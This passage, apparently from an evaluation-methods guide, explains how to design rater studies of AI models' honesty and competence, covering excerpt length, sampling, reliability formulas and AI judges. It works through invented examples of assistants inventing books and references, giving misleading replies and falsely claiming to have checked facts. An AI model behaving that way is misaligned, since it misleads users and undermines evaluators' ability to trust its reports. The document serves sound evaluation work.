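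Experts need to judge replies when an ordinary reader can't spot an error or omission and the relevant facts won't fit on a fact sheet. Medical and legal advice often meets both conditions. For questions about opening hours and membership fees, a librarian can write the fact sheet once, and any careful reader can use it to check the replies.

Some honesty questions need both lay raters and experts. To find out whether Assistant G's reply about the Plus card is misleading, the library could show it to visitors and ask, "Do you need a Plus card to borrow audiobooks as often as you like?" A librarian could then compare their answers with the facts. Visitors are the best people to ask because the aim is to learn what visitors would conclude, and they don't need to know that the conclusion is false.

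A budget can buy many lay ratings or a few expert ones. Suppose a librarian costs £3 per excerpt and a visitor 50p, so that £480 buys either two librarians or twelve visitors for each of the library's 80 excerpts. When they score competence from 1 to 7, a librarian's random error is typically 1 point and a visitor's is 1.5. Visitors as a group also score 0.8 points too high. (These figures are invented, like the rest of the library's.)

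The typical error of an average score combines the shared error with what remains of the random error:

typical error = √(shared error² + random error² / number of raters)

This gives an error of about 0.71 for two librarians and 0.91 for twelve visitors. Even 120 visitors would have an error of 0.81, because adding more of them doesn't reduce their shared generosity. If the library has a pass mark, it should pay for the librarians. If it only needs to rank the assistants, and visitors are equally generous to all of them, that generosity doesn't affect the ranking. The error that matters for twelve visitors then falls to 0.43, which makes them the better purchase. But assuming equal generosity is risky when some assistants write much more persuasively than others.

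The library can check the assumption by splitting the money between librarians and visitors. Two librarians rate four randomly chosen excerpts from each assistant, 32 in all, for £192. Seven visitors rate all 80 excerpts for £280. Comparing the two groups' ratings of the 32 shared excerpts shows roughly how generous the visitors are and whether they missed any serious faults. Four excerpts per assistant are too few to correct each assistant's score separately, but they might still show whether visitors are much more generous to some assistants than to others. The selection has to be random because librarians who read only the excerpts that visitors flagged would never find the faults that every visitor missed.

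An AI judge can also score all 80 excerpts at almost no cost, and the same 32 can be used to test it. It is most likely to be useful for narrow yes/no questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and an AI judge decided whether replies broke a specific rule. Kappa between the judge and the people was 0.71, close to the agreement among the people. Results vary more for broader qualities. In Contreras's study, the correlation between AI judges and people on single replies ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness.

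The library should run the judge several times on each excerpt, because its verdict can change between runs. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), an AI judge gave yes/no verdicts on the same 240 cases three times, and all three verdicts matched in 82.5% of cases. Repeated runs can expose this inconsistency, but not a mistake the judge makes every time.

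The librarians should score their 32 excerpts before seeing the AI judge's verdicts, because reading its reasoning first may sway them. The library can then count the serious faults that the librarians found and the judge missed, and the honest replies that the judge wrongly flagged. If the judge misses invented references, for instance, someone with access to the catalogue should check the references in the other 48 excerpts.

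## Choosing the length and the place of the excerpt

Raters in the library study see only four turns of each conversation. Suppose the staff chose that length because it fits on one screen, and took the excerpt from wherever the conversation looked interesting. Both decisions can change the scores. A longer excerpt shows more of the assistant's behaviour, but raters get through fewer conversations for the same money. Where the excerpt comes from matters because an assistant that answers the first question well may go wrong on the fifth.

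### Thin slices of human behaviour

Most research on short samples is about people. Ambady and Rosenthal coined the term "thin slice" in *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (1992). They combined 38 results from studies in which people rated someone after at most five minutes of video, sound or text. The studies compared these ratings with an outcome, such as a supervisor's opinion of a therapist or whether a speaker was lying. The average correlation was 0.39. The median was lower, about 0.30, because some studies had much stronger results than the rest.

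Watching for longer did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount. The average correlation was 0.33 for samples under 30 seconds and 0.45 for samples of four to five minutes, but these averages come from only seven and four results, respectively. The studies also differed in whom people watched and what they had to predict, so the comparison could easily miss a real benefit of watching longer. Murphy and Hall call it an imprecise test for this reason.

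The 0.39 is a poor forecast for the library for two other reasons. It describes the combined judgement of a panel, with a median of 37 judges per study, while the library has five raters. Some of the outcomes were also impressions. Studies of teaching, for example, often used students' ratings as the measure of a good teacher. Viewers' ratings of a short clip could predict the students' ratings because both groups liked the same manner, whether or not the students had learned anything.

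A better test varies the length within one study. Carney, Colvin and Hall, in *A Thin Slice Perspective on the Accuracy of First Impressions*, filmed pairs of students getting to know each other for five minutes. They randomly assigned each of 334 judges to one clip length, and each judge rated ten people. They measured accuracy as the correlation between a judge's ratings and the best available measure of each quality, such as a test score or the combined reports of the person, their friends and their parents.

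| Quality judged | 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 45 seconds | 60 seconds | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Intelligence | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Average of all eight qualities | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Carney and colleagues recommend 60 seconds, because accuracy at five minutes was not significantly higher. However, only 24 judges saw the full five minutes, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

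Of the eight qualities, intelligence is the closest to competence, and judges rated it no more accurately when they saw more. The position of the clip made a clearer difference. Accuracy was 0.11 for clips from the first minute, 0.30 for the third and 0.26 for the fifth. The researchers suggest that strangers are nervous at first and later act more like themselves. They did not ask anyone to judge honesty.

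Murphy and Hall describe a similar study by Krzyzaniak and colleagues, with clips from 30 seconds to five minutes. Accuracy did not rise with length for all the personality traits combined, but some traits were exceptions. Recommending one length for every quality would therefore be hard to defend, even for videos of people.

### Three questions about a slice

Murphy and Hall divide the research into three questions: whether a slice represents the whole interaction, whether it predicts something else, and whether people judge more accurately when the slice is longer.

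Researchers test whether a slice represents the whole by correlating it with the full recording or with other slices. In one study of 15-minute medical interviews, ratings of rapport from the beginning, middle and end correlated at 0.60 to 0.82. Those figures may be too high if the same raters scored the three slices in a row and carried over their first impression. By contrast, how much someone talked in one minute did not predict how much they talked in another. Mothers' play with their deaf children also varied so much that three-minute slices misrepresented an 18-minute session.

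The work on counselling is closer to rating transcripts, because researchers coded what counsellors said, such as open-ended questions and affirmations. Six two-minute slices represented the whole session of 20 to 30 minutes adequately, and four did almost as well. The slices came from every quarter of the session, so this result doesn't support using a single slice of eight or twelve minutes.

All these correlations describe rank order. If every assistant behaves better in its first two replies than later, ratings of four-turn excerpts could put the assistants in the right order but still be too high to compare reliably with a pass mark.

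How well a short excerpt predicts other measures needs to be tested separately. Murphy, Hall and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions*, compared one-minute slices with full five-minute videos in five studies. The one-minute slices predicted other measures somewhat less well than the full videos. When two minutes were combined, the loss in predictive validity was relatively small for five of the six behaviours, which included smiling, nodding and gazing.

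Murphy and Hall knew of only one study that tested how the length of a written text affects the accuracy of judgements. Its researchers divided students' two-page personal narratives into fifths, and readers judged the writers' personalities from one fifth or from several in sequence. They judged extraversion, agreeableness and openness more accurately from longer versions. However, they judged neuroticism less accurately from the complete text than from any shortened version that started at the beginning, because they learned nothing accurate about that trait from the last fifth.

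### What carries over to AI transcripts

Most thin-slice studies used faces and voices, and the main explanation for their results is that people reveal things through expression and tone without meaning to. That explanation doesn't apply to an assistant's written reply. Recent work still concentrates on behaviour that a transcript leaves out. For example, *How Long?* (Murphy, Ruben and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of measuring gaze, gestures, nods and smiles.

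When judges in the older studies had only transcripts, their ratings correlated with the outcomes at 0.29, compared with 0.54 when they saw the face and body. The transcript figure comes from six results, and the difference was not statistically significant. Ambady and Rosenthal also mention earlier reviews in which hearing or reading the words considerably improved lie detection. Many of the studies in those reviews used longer samples, and Ambady and Rosenthal suggest that words may become more informative as people observe for longer. If that is right, results from a minute of silent video are a poor guide to how much of a transcript a rater needs.

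Honesty and competence also differ in how much of them a reader can see. With an answer key, a rater can judge the competence of one answer from one complete exchange. More turns can also show how the assistant handles a follow-up question. For honesty, extra turns help only if they contain relevant evidence, such as a contradiction. Twenty more turns about e-readers would not show that Assistant G had left out a fact about the Plus card.

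### Length in studies of text and chatbots

In *The Art of Audience Engagement*, Schmälzle, Lim and colleagues (2025) applied thin slicing to transcripts of 128 science talks, each 8 to 12 minutes long. Two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash 1.5, scored the quality of each complete talk and of its opening 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 75%. The researchers repeated this with five differently worded instructions per model, then correlated the scores for each opening with the scores for the full talks.

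| Share of the talk scored | Average correlation with the full-talk score |
|---|---|
| 1% (about 15 words) | 0.19 |
| 5% | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.61 |
| 20% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 75% | 0.72 |

The researchers' evidence does not fully support their conclusion that the first tenth of a talk contains most of what a judge needs. They compared each model's score for an opening with the same model's score for the whole talk, so a model that consistently gave the wrong talks high scores would produce the same pattern. The correlation was also only 0.72 when the model had read three quarters of the talk. The models' scores may have been too inconsistent to correlate much more highly, in which case the levelling-off after 10% is little evidence of how much information the rest of the talk contained.

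Sixty people also rated talks, but they read only the opening 20% of 24 talks, about half a page to a page each, because internal tests had shown that people would struggle to read whole ones. Their average scores correlated with the models' at 0.69, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.40 to 0.86. These results show some agreement between human and model judgements, but not how human judgements change with length.

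The raters were judging rhetorical quality, which a good opening can reveal. They could not have learned from the first minute that the speaker's conclusion was wrong. Similarly, the first lines of a reply may show that an assistant writes clearly without showing whether its advice is correct.

*What is wrong with you?* (Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2022) is an older study of spoken conversations with an Amazon chatbot, and is useful as history. Annotators read the transcripts, marked each reply as appropriate or not, and scored each whole conversation from 1 to 5. The average of the reply marks correlated with the whole-conversation scores at 0.50, so it was a poor substitute for asking annotators about the whole conversation.

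The same average correlated at only 0.16 with the scores users gave their own conversations. The researchers point out that annotators could reread a transcript, while users may have forgotten earlier parts of a spoken exchange. Annotators also could not hear the user's tone of voice. A computer's estimate of how positive the user sounded correlated with users' scores at 0.38.

This is a reason to end an excerpt after the user's next message instead of after the assistant's reply. If the visitor writes "That's not what I asked", the rater learns something that the reply alone didn't show. Ghazarian and colleagues also cite earlier work in which annotators agreed more when they saw the user's next message. But the visitor's reaction can mislead raters about honesty, because a visitor who thanks Assistant C for the invented book doesn't know that it is invented.

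In *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 chatbots ask zero, three, five or seven follow-up questions before answering. Nine online workers then rated each of 141 conversations, and average helpfulness stayed between 3.89 and 4.09 out of 5 at every length. But among the people who had held the conversations, average satisfaction on questions that suited discussion was 3.64 when the chatbot answered at once and 4.33 when it asked seven questions, although three or five questions brought no improvement.

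This study compared different conversations, so it can't show what happens when raters see more or less of the same conversation. The researchers also expected each rating to take about 70 seconds, and some raters may have skimmed the longer conversations.

None of these studies tested how accurately people judge an AI assistant's honesty or competence from the same conversation at several lengths. The library could run that test itself, using 40 long conversations in which a librarian has checked every reply against the facts. Different raters would see four turns, twelve turns or the whole conversation, with the same fact sheet, and all would score the same reply. If the scored reply varied, a change in the scores could come from a better or worse answer in the added text.

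### The arithmetic of rare dishonesty

A short excerpt can also miss dishonest behaviour altogether. If each of an assistant's turns has the same chance of being dishonest, independently of the others, then:

chance of at least one dishonest turn = 1 − (1 − share of turns that are dishonest)^(number of turns)

Suppose 2% of an assistant's turns are dishonest. An excerpt with five of its turns contains a dishonest one 9.6% of the time, because 1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096. An excerpt with 50 of its turns contains one 63.6% of the time. (The user's messages don't count here.)

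The library's excerpts contain only two of the assistant's turns, which lowers the chance that an excerpt includes a dishonest turn to 4%. Even ten such excerpts have only a 33% chance of including one, so perfect raters would find no dishonesty in this assistant two times out of three. The library would need 149 of the assistant's turns to have a 95% chance of including a dishonest one.

The same arithmetic makes studies with different excerpt lengths hard to compare. If raters mark an excerpt as dishonest whenever it contains one dishonest turn, they will mark about 10% of this assistant's five-turn excerpts and 64% of its 50-turn excerpts as dishonest, even though it behaves the same way in both. Researchers who report the share of excerpts marked dishonest should also report the excerpt length or the share of individual turns that are dishonest.

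In real conversations, turns are rarely independent. An assistant that has invented a book may invent its chapters too when the visitor asks for details. A visitor may also spend a whole conversation on a subject the assistant handles badly. Dishonest turns then cluster in a few conversations, and reading more of one conversation helps much less than it would if turns were independent.

In this invented comparison, 2% of the assistant's turns are dishonest in every row. Each figure is the chance of seeing at least one dishonest turn.

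| Where the dishonest turns occur | One excerpt of 5 turns | One excerpt of 50 turns | Ten excerpts of 5 turns from different conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, in any conversation | 9.6% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| In a tenth of conversations, where a fifth of turns are dishonest | 6.7% | 10.0% | 50.1% |
| In 2% of conversations, where every turn is dishonest | 2.0% | 2.0% | 18.3% |

If dishonesty clusters, ten short excerpts are far more likely to include some of it than one long excerpt with the same number of turns. The library won't know in advance how strongly it clusters, so spreading the reading across conversations is the safer choice. (How to divide a budget between more transcripts and more raters is a separate calculation.)

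Dependence can also make a long excerpt more revealing. Suppose an assistant tells the truth in every 50-turn conversation until its closing summary, where it always falsely claims to have checked something. Again, 2% of its turns are dishonest. A rater who reads the whole conversation or only the last five turns will always read the false claim, but one who reads only the first five never will.

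Raters can notice some faults, such as the contradictory statements about Sunday opening, only by comparing turns. The library should therefore have them read some whole conversations, even if most of its excerpts are short.

### When longer texts tire raters

A rater who may have been reading for half an hour still has to notice a dishonest turn in the excerpt. There is little direct evidence on this. Schmälzle and colleagues shortened their talks because people had difficulty with the full versions. Huang and colleagues found in pilot sessions that ten or more follow-up questions tired participants, but those people were talking to the chatbot and filling in questionnaires, not reading someone else's conversation.

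An invented example shows how much tiredness could matter. Suppose raters read 50 independent turns, and each turn has a 2% chance of being dishonest. If they read the turns as ten short excerpts, with breaks, they notice 60% of the dishonest ones and have a 45% chance of catching at least one. If they read them as one long excerpt in a single sitting, they notice only 30%, and their chance of catching at least one falls to 26%.

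Long excerpts also give raters more chances to raise a false alarm. If a rater wrongly objects to 1% of honest turns, an entirely honest five-turn excerpt will fail about 5% of the time and an entirely honest 50-turn excerpt about 39%. Asking raters to mark the turn they object to lets researchers check each objection and see whether raters find fewer problems towards the end.

One way to measure raters' tiredness is to place the same dishonest reply early in the excerpt for some raters and late for others, making sure the conversation makes sense in both versions. If raters notice the late reply less often, the excerpts are too long or the raters need breaks.

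### Opening, final and random excerpts

Opening excerpts are easy to cut and need no background. If the staff ask every assistant the same first question, the openings are also directly comparable. But in research on people, slices from the middle of an interaction generally represented the whole better than slices from the beginning or end, according to Murphy and Hall, and researchers often skip the first minute. Still, in research on medical visits and technical support calls, the first minute or two helped predict important outcomes for patients and customers.

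An assistant's first reply may be untypical, though not because of nerves, the usual explanation for weak openings. The assistant has no earlier statement to contradict, and the user hasn't yet objected to anything. Raters who see only openings can't tell whether an assistant keeps to a correct answer when a user insists that it is wrong.

Excerpts from the end of a conversation show how it turned out, including any late correction, but they often refer to something said earlier, such as "the second option". Without the preceding turns, a rater may also be unable to tell whether the user left because the assistant fully answered their question or because it was no help.

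Random selection is the best way to estimate how an assistant usually behaves, because the staff's preferences don't affect which replies raters see. The library still has to decide whether to select from all replies at once or to select a conversation first. Suppose it has 90 short conversations with two replies each and 10 long ones with 32 replies each. Assistant B is dishonest in 5% of its replies in the long conversations and never in the short ones. That makes 16 dishonest replies out of 500, or 3.2%. If the staff choose a conversation at random and then a reply within it, they will pick a dishonest reply only 0.5% of the time, because nine out of ten conversations are short.

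Both methods are valid, but it is misleading to report the result of one as if it came from the other. Drawing from a list of all 500 replies estimates how often a reply is dishonest, while drawing conversations first gives each conversation equal weight, whatever its length.

A random cut can, for example, separate a question from its answer. The library could instead select a reply at random and build the excerpt around it. Raters would see the visitor's question, any earlier messages needed to understand it, the reply and the visitor's next message. They would score only the selected reply. Excerpts would vary in length, but each would contain a complete exchange.

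### How striking excerpts bias the result

Staff who choose excerpts by hand tend to pick the memorable ones, which can exaggerate a problem or, worse, hide a difference between assistants. Suppose Assistants A and D each have 200 excerpts, of which 10 of A's and 40 of D's are misleading. A random sample of ten from each would contain, on average, 0.5 misleading excerpts from A and two from D. If the staff instead choose the ten most alarming excerpts from each, all 20 will be misleading, and the two assistants will look equally dishonest even though D misleads visitors four times as often. Choosing the ten most impressive excerpts from each would hide the difference just as completely.

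Excerpts chosen for their extreme scores also tend to look more extreme than they are when the first reader's judgement is unreliable. In the earlier library example, one rater's competence scores had a reliability of 0.40. Suppose the average score is 5 and a librarian picks out the excerpts she scored 2. Some of those excerpts are poor, but she happened to score others too low. New raters with the same overall average should score them about 5 − 0.40 × 3, or 3.8. If the library then installed an updated assistant and compared its scores with the librarian's original 2s, it could mistake the rise from 2 to 3.8 for an improvement in the assistant.

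Selection can happen before the staff see any transcripts. People who post conversations online are likely to choose funny or outrageous ones. In the study by Ghazarian and colleagues, the Amazon users' scores came only from people who chose to leave a score. Removing conversations that are too long to read would also bias a study if assistants behave differently in long conversations.

Hand-picked excerpts are still useful for training raters and for showing that a fault can occur. The library can look for rare faults and also estimate the overall rate if it includes extra suspicious excerpts and corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a program flags 100 of an assistant's 2,000 excerpts as suspicious. Raters read 50 flagged excerpts and 50 others, each set chosen at random. They find that 20 of the 50 flagged excerpts and one of the 50 others are misleading.

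The raw result is 21 out of 100, or 21%. But flagged excerpts make up only 5% of the total, so the library should weight the two groups by their real sizes:

(100 × 20/50 + 1,900 × 1/50) / 2,000 = 3.9%

Nearly half of that estimate comes from the single misleading excerpt in the unflagged group. If the raters had found none there, the estimate would have been 2.0%, and if they had found two, 5.8%. The library should therefore spend part of its budget reading more unflagged excerpts, even though most will be dull.

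## Deciding how many raters and transcripts are needed

The library planned to have five raters read ten excerpts per assistant, which gives 50 ratings of each quality for each assistant. Whether 50 is enough depends on why ratings vary. If all 50 came from different people reading the same conversation, the library would learn a lot about that conversation but little about the assistant. Having one person rate 50 conversations would cover the assistant much better, but the results would depend on that person's judgment alone.

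### The Spearman-Brown formula

The simplest calculation treats each rating as the assistant's long-run average plus a random error. (The long-run average is what unlimited ratings of the same kind would give, which may still be wrong.) If the long-run averages have variance A across assistants and the errors have variance E, the reliability of one rating is r = A / (A + E). Averaging k ratings with independent errors divides the error variance by k, so the reliability of the average is A / (A + E/k). Rewriting this in terms of r gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

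reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula also works in blocks. If r is the reliability of an average of 37 ratings, k is the number of such blocks. To find how many blocks a target requires, rearrange it:

k = target × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − target))

In Contreras, models received a median of 37 human ratings each, and their average responsiveness scores had a reliability of 0.47. Reaching 0.80, a conventional standard, would take about 4.5 times as many ratings (0.80 × 0.53 / (0.47 × 0.20)), or about 167 per model.

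| Trait | Reliability with about 37 ratings | Ratings per model needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.62 | 91 |
| Boldness | 0.50 | 148 |
| Responsiveness | 0.47 | 167 |
| Deference | 0.31 | 330 |
| Verbosity | 0.31 | 330 |

Raters scored all five traits together, so the number of ratings needed depends on the least reliable traits. Collecting 330 ratings for each of 25 models would mean 8,250 in total, about nine times the 906 that Contreras collected. At Contreras's rate of $2.50 for six ratings, raters' pay would rise from under $400 to about $3,400.

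These numbers are valid only if the new ratings come from the same mix of replies and raters as the old ones and their errors are just as independent. That won't be true if the extra raters score the same replies again. With about three ratings per reply, as before, 330 ratings would need about 110 replies, but the study had only 100 per model, and those answered just 20 prompts. It also won't be true if the new raters are less careful, or if the old raters do the extra work and repeat their personal preferences.

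The starting reliability of 0.47 is uncertain too. With 25 models, the usual 95% interval would run from about 0.12 to 0.73, even if all the ratings were independent. The number of ratings needed to reach a reliability of 0.80 could therefore be anywhere from about 60 to more than 1,000.

### Splitting the error into its sources

The Spearman-Brown formula treats all error as one kind, so the library can't use it to decide whether to pay for more transcripts or more raters. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates each source of variation separately. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, applied it to 120 pieces of writing by 30 students of Chinese. Two people and seven AI models scored each piece. The researchers wanted to measure the students, so they treated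 differences between tasks and between raters as sources of error. A generalizability study estimates the size of each source, and a decision study uses those estimates to predict the reliability of other designs.

The library wants to measure assistants. Suppose a pilot produces the following variances for competence scores from 1 to 7. (They are invented, and each transcript supplies one excerpt.)

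- **Assistant, 0.20:** real differences between the assistants' long-run averages.
- **Transcript within assistant, 0.40:** an assistant does better in some conversations than in others.
- **Assistant by rater, 0.05:** a rater favours a particular assistant, perhaps because they like its cheerful style.
- **Remainder, 0.80:** reactions to particular transcripts, slips and everything else.

Raters also differ in strictness, but this doesn't affect comparisons if the same raters read every assistant's transcripts. For a study in which every rater reads every transcript:

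error variance = 0.40 / transcripts + 0.05 / raters + 0.80 / (transcripts × raters)

reliability = 0.20 / (0.20 + error variance)

Each row of the table uses 50 ratings per assistant.

| Transcripts by raters | Error from transcripts | Error from assistant by rater | Remainder | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 10 | 0.080 | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.66 |
| 10 by 5 (the library's plan) | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.75 |
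| 25 by 2 | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.78 |
| 50 by 1 | 0.008 | 0.050 | 0.016 | 0.73 |

With 5 transcripts and 10 raters, most of the error comes from which five transcripts the staff happened to pick, so adding raters barely helps. Doubling the raters to 20 raises reliability only to 0.69, although the Spearman-Brown formula would give 0.80 for twice as many ratings. Even unlimited raters could not raise it above 0.71.

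With 50 transcripts and one rater, the choice of conversations hardly matters, but any preference that rater has for an assistant goes straight into the result. Reading more transcripts doesn't dilute it, so reliability could never quite reach 0.80. The design with 25 transcripts and two raters does best because it keeps both errors fairly small. The remainder is the same in every row and doesn't affect the choice. For a fixed number of ratings per assistant, the best number of raters is:

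√(ratings × assistant-by-rater variance / transcript variance)

Here that is √(50 × 0.05 / 0.40), or 2.5.

The library can raise reliability further by giving each rater different transcripts. If it collected 50 transcripts per assistant and each of its five raters read a different ten, the transcript error would be 0.008, the assistant-by-rater error would be 0.010, and reliability would rise to 0.85. Each rater would still read 80 transcripts, as in the original plan. But the staff would have to hold 400 conversations instead of 80, and they couldn't measure agreement unless at least two raters read some of the same transcripts.

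Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the single-rater limit using AI judges instead of people. Nine judges scored answers from 42 AI systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations). On questions from MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot test, a single judge's reliability could not exceed 0.60, however many questions it scored. That panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, and with six current judges the limit was 0.798.

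Better instructions reduced the number of judges needed far more cheaply than extra questions could. In a matched comparison on the same MT-Bench questions, Anand replaced a general scoring guide with the test's own instructions, a ten-point scale and reference answers for some questions. The number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.80 with 30 questions fell from 18 to 3. Anand made all three changes at once, so we can't tell which one mattered, but the reference answers served a similar purpose to the library's fact sheets. The library should improve its question and fact sheets before it pays for more raters.

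### When strictness cancels out

Suppose one of two raters scores everything a point too low. If both read every assistant's transcripts, every average falls by half a point and the gaps between assistants stay the same. But if these two read only the transcripts for Assistants A to D, and two other people read those for E to H, only the averages for A to D fall by half a point. An assistant could then rank lower because of who read its transcripts.

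If raters' strictness has a variance of 0.25 and each assistant has its own raters, the error variance grows by 0.25 divided by the number of raters. With 25 transcripts and 2 raters, reliability drops from 0.78 to 0.52, and with 50 transcripts and 1 rater, it drops from 0.73 to 0.38. The design with 5 transcripts and 10 raters was the least reliable of the three, but it becomes the most reliable because ten raters average out much of the difference in strictness, and its reliability drops only from 0.66 to 0.61.

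Rater strictness cancels out when assistants are compared if each rater reads the same number of transcripts from every assistant, as in the design with five raters sharing 50 transcripts. The raters don't all have to read the same transcripts. Strictness still matters if the library uses a pass mark, and the absolute-agreement ICC also takes it into account. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) likewise defines an absolute reliability that counts every source of error, alongside a relative one.

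### Why the published advice conflicts

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends collecting one rating per item and rating as many items as the budget allows. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems. The researchers simulated thousands of smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and checked how often a repeat of a study matched the direction of every significant difference between systems in the original. For the same total number of ratings, they compared rating each document once with rating half as many documents twice.

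More documents can help because raters agree more closely on how systems rank over many documents than on one. In Riley and colleagues' English–Chinese data, two raters' rankings of the systems had an average rank correlation of only 0.29 on single documents but 0.85 over all the documents they shared. Riley and colleagues also recommend giving all systems' translations of a document to the same rater and dividing the work equally between raters, so a study with one rating per item still uses more than one rater.

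*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reached a similar answer in another field, using online workers to evaluate automatic explanations of what individual units in a neural network respond to. For most budgets, the best number of raters per input was one or two, depending on the method of combining their answers. The researchers chose two raters per input and 90 inputs per unit.

By contrast, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common metrics. They fitted a simulator to real ratings, such as judgements of how toxic online comments are, and used it to compare two AI models' answers with people's. When the total number of ratings was fixed, as many as 100 ratings per item sometimes gave more reproducible results than fewer ratings each for more items.

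These studies conflict partly because they use ratings for different purposes. The translators' ratings measured the systems' quality, so errors on single documents could average out. The simulations tested models against people's ratings. One metric was the gap between a model's answer and the average human answer to each item, and that average is unreliable with only a few raters. The library is in the first situation when it ranks assistants, and in the second when it checks which of two AI judges is closer to human opinion on each excerpt.

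The way the differences between models were simulated may also favour more raters. Homan and colleagues made one model worse by disturbing the distribution that generated its answers. If the disturbance affects most items, a few items are enough to reveal it. Real assistants may differ in only a few conversations, and a study with many raters but very few conversations could miss them all.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, pointed out that the earlier simulations treated every rating as if it came from a new person. Real raters carry their habits from one item to the next. They therefore resampled whole raters from existing data, including 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety, and compared the results with a version that ignored who gave each rating.

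| Data and metric | Best ratings per item and total, ignoring habits | Best ratings per item and total, keeping habits |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations, average error | 40 per item, 1,000 in total | 100 per item, 1,000 in total |
| Toxic comments, average error | 9 per item, 500 in total | 20 per item, 1,000 in total |
| Toxic comments, accuracy against the most common answer | 1 per item, 500 in total | 1 per item, 2,500 in total |

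The totals are the smallest ones tested that gave a statistically significant difference. Keeping raters' habits increased either the best number of ratings per item or the total, but one rating per comment remained best for accuracy. The jumps in ratings per item are imprecise because the researchers tested every number up to 10 but only multiples of 20 after that. When they made the two models more alike, the best numbers of ratings per item for average error rose only from 80 to 100 and from 8 to 10, although both totals rose from 1,000 to 2,500. The evidence that using the same raters repeatedly makes a study more expensive is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular number of raters.

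To rank assistants by their average scores, the library should follow Riley and colleagues and spread its ratings over many transcripts, with several raters sharing the work. They warn that evaluations outside translation may have different sources of noise, so the library still needs a pilot.

### From a pilot to a final sample size

The library should first decide which difference between assistants would change its choice. Suppose half a point on the seven-point scale would. The library can compare that with a design's minimum detectable difference, the smallest gap between two measured averages that counts as statistically significant. Anand recommends reporting this figure alongside any measured difference, and the library can also use it for planning:

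minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

The original plan, ten transcripts by five raters, has an error variance of 0.066 and a minimum detectable difference of 0.71 points, which is too large for the library's purpose. The term "minimum detectable difference" is slightly misleading, because a study would detect a real difference of exactly this size only about half the time. Using 2.8 instead of 1.96 in the calculation gives the difference that a study would detect 80% of the time.

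The next step is a pilot that includes everything that will vary in the full study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives this advice for AI judges, and it applies equally to people. The library could put the same six questions to each of the eight assistants, so that none gets an easier set, and have four raters each rate all 48 transcripts, for 192 ratings. Statistical software can then fit a crossed random-effects model, which estimates how much of the variance comes from assistants, transcripts and raters.

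The staff then enter the estimates into the error formula and compare designs. Suppose the pilot confirms the invented variances. If several raters share the transcripts equally and each transcript gets one rating, the error variance is (0.40 + 0.80) / transcripts + 0.05 / raters. With 110 transcripts per assistant and ten raters, it is 0.0159, and the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference. Each rater would read 11 transcripts from each assistant, or 88 in all, compared with 80 in the original plan, and the total number of ratings would rise from 400 to 880.

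A pilot this small gives rough estimates, so the library should repeat the calculation with less favourable values. If the assistant-by-rater variance were 0.10, the smallest difference the same design could detect 80% of the time would be 0.57 points. The staff could accept this limit or recruit more raters. They should also have a second person read about a tenth of the transcripts to check agreement during the full study.

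For a final choice between two assistants, the library could ask visitors to pick the better of two replies. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) estimates the number of judgements needed as 2.63 / d², where d is the difference between the winner's share of comparisons and one half. If one assistant wins 56% of 50 pilot comparisons, d is 0.06 and the library needs about 731 judgements. But the 95% interval for that share runs from about 42% to 70%. The library would need only 66 judgements if the true share were 70%, and no number would be enough to identify a winner if it were 50%.

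These calculations suit average scores. A search for rare dishonesty needs its own calculation, based on how rare the dishonesty is.

### Mistakes to avoid

Treating ratings as independent makes a study look more precise than it is. In the original plan, each assistant has 50 ratings but only ten transcripts and five raters. If the staff divide the total variance of the ratings, including differences in rater strictness, by 50, they get an error variance of 0.03 instead of 0.066. They would then accept a gap of 0.48 points as significant when they need 0.71. The crossed random-effects model avoids this error if the staff record which rater gave each score.

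Scoring a transcript repeatedly with the same AI judge does not add raters. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, found about 15 times as much noise between different AI judges as between repeat runs of one judge. Repeat scores can also be copies of earlier answers. In Anand's study, the service that connected the researcher to the judges initially returned saved copies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

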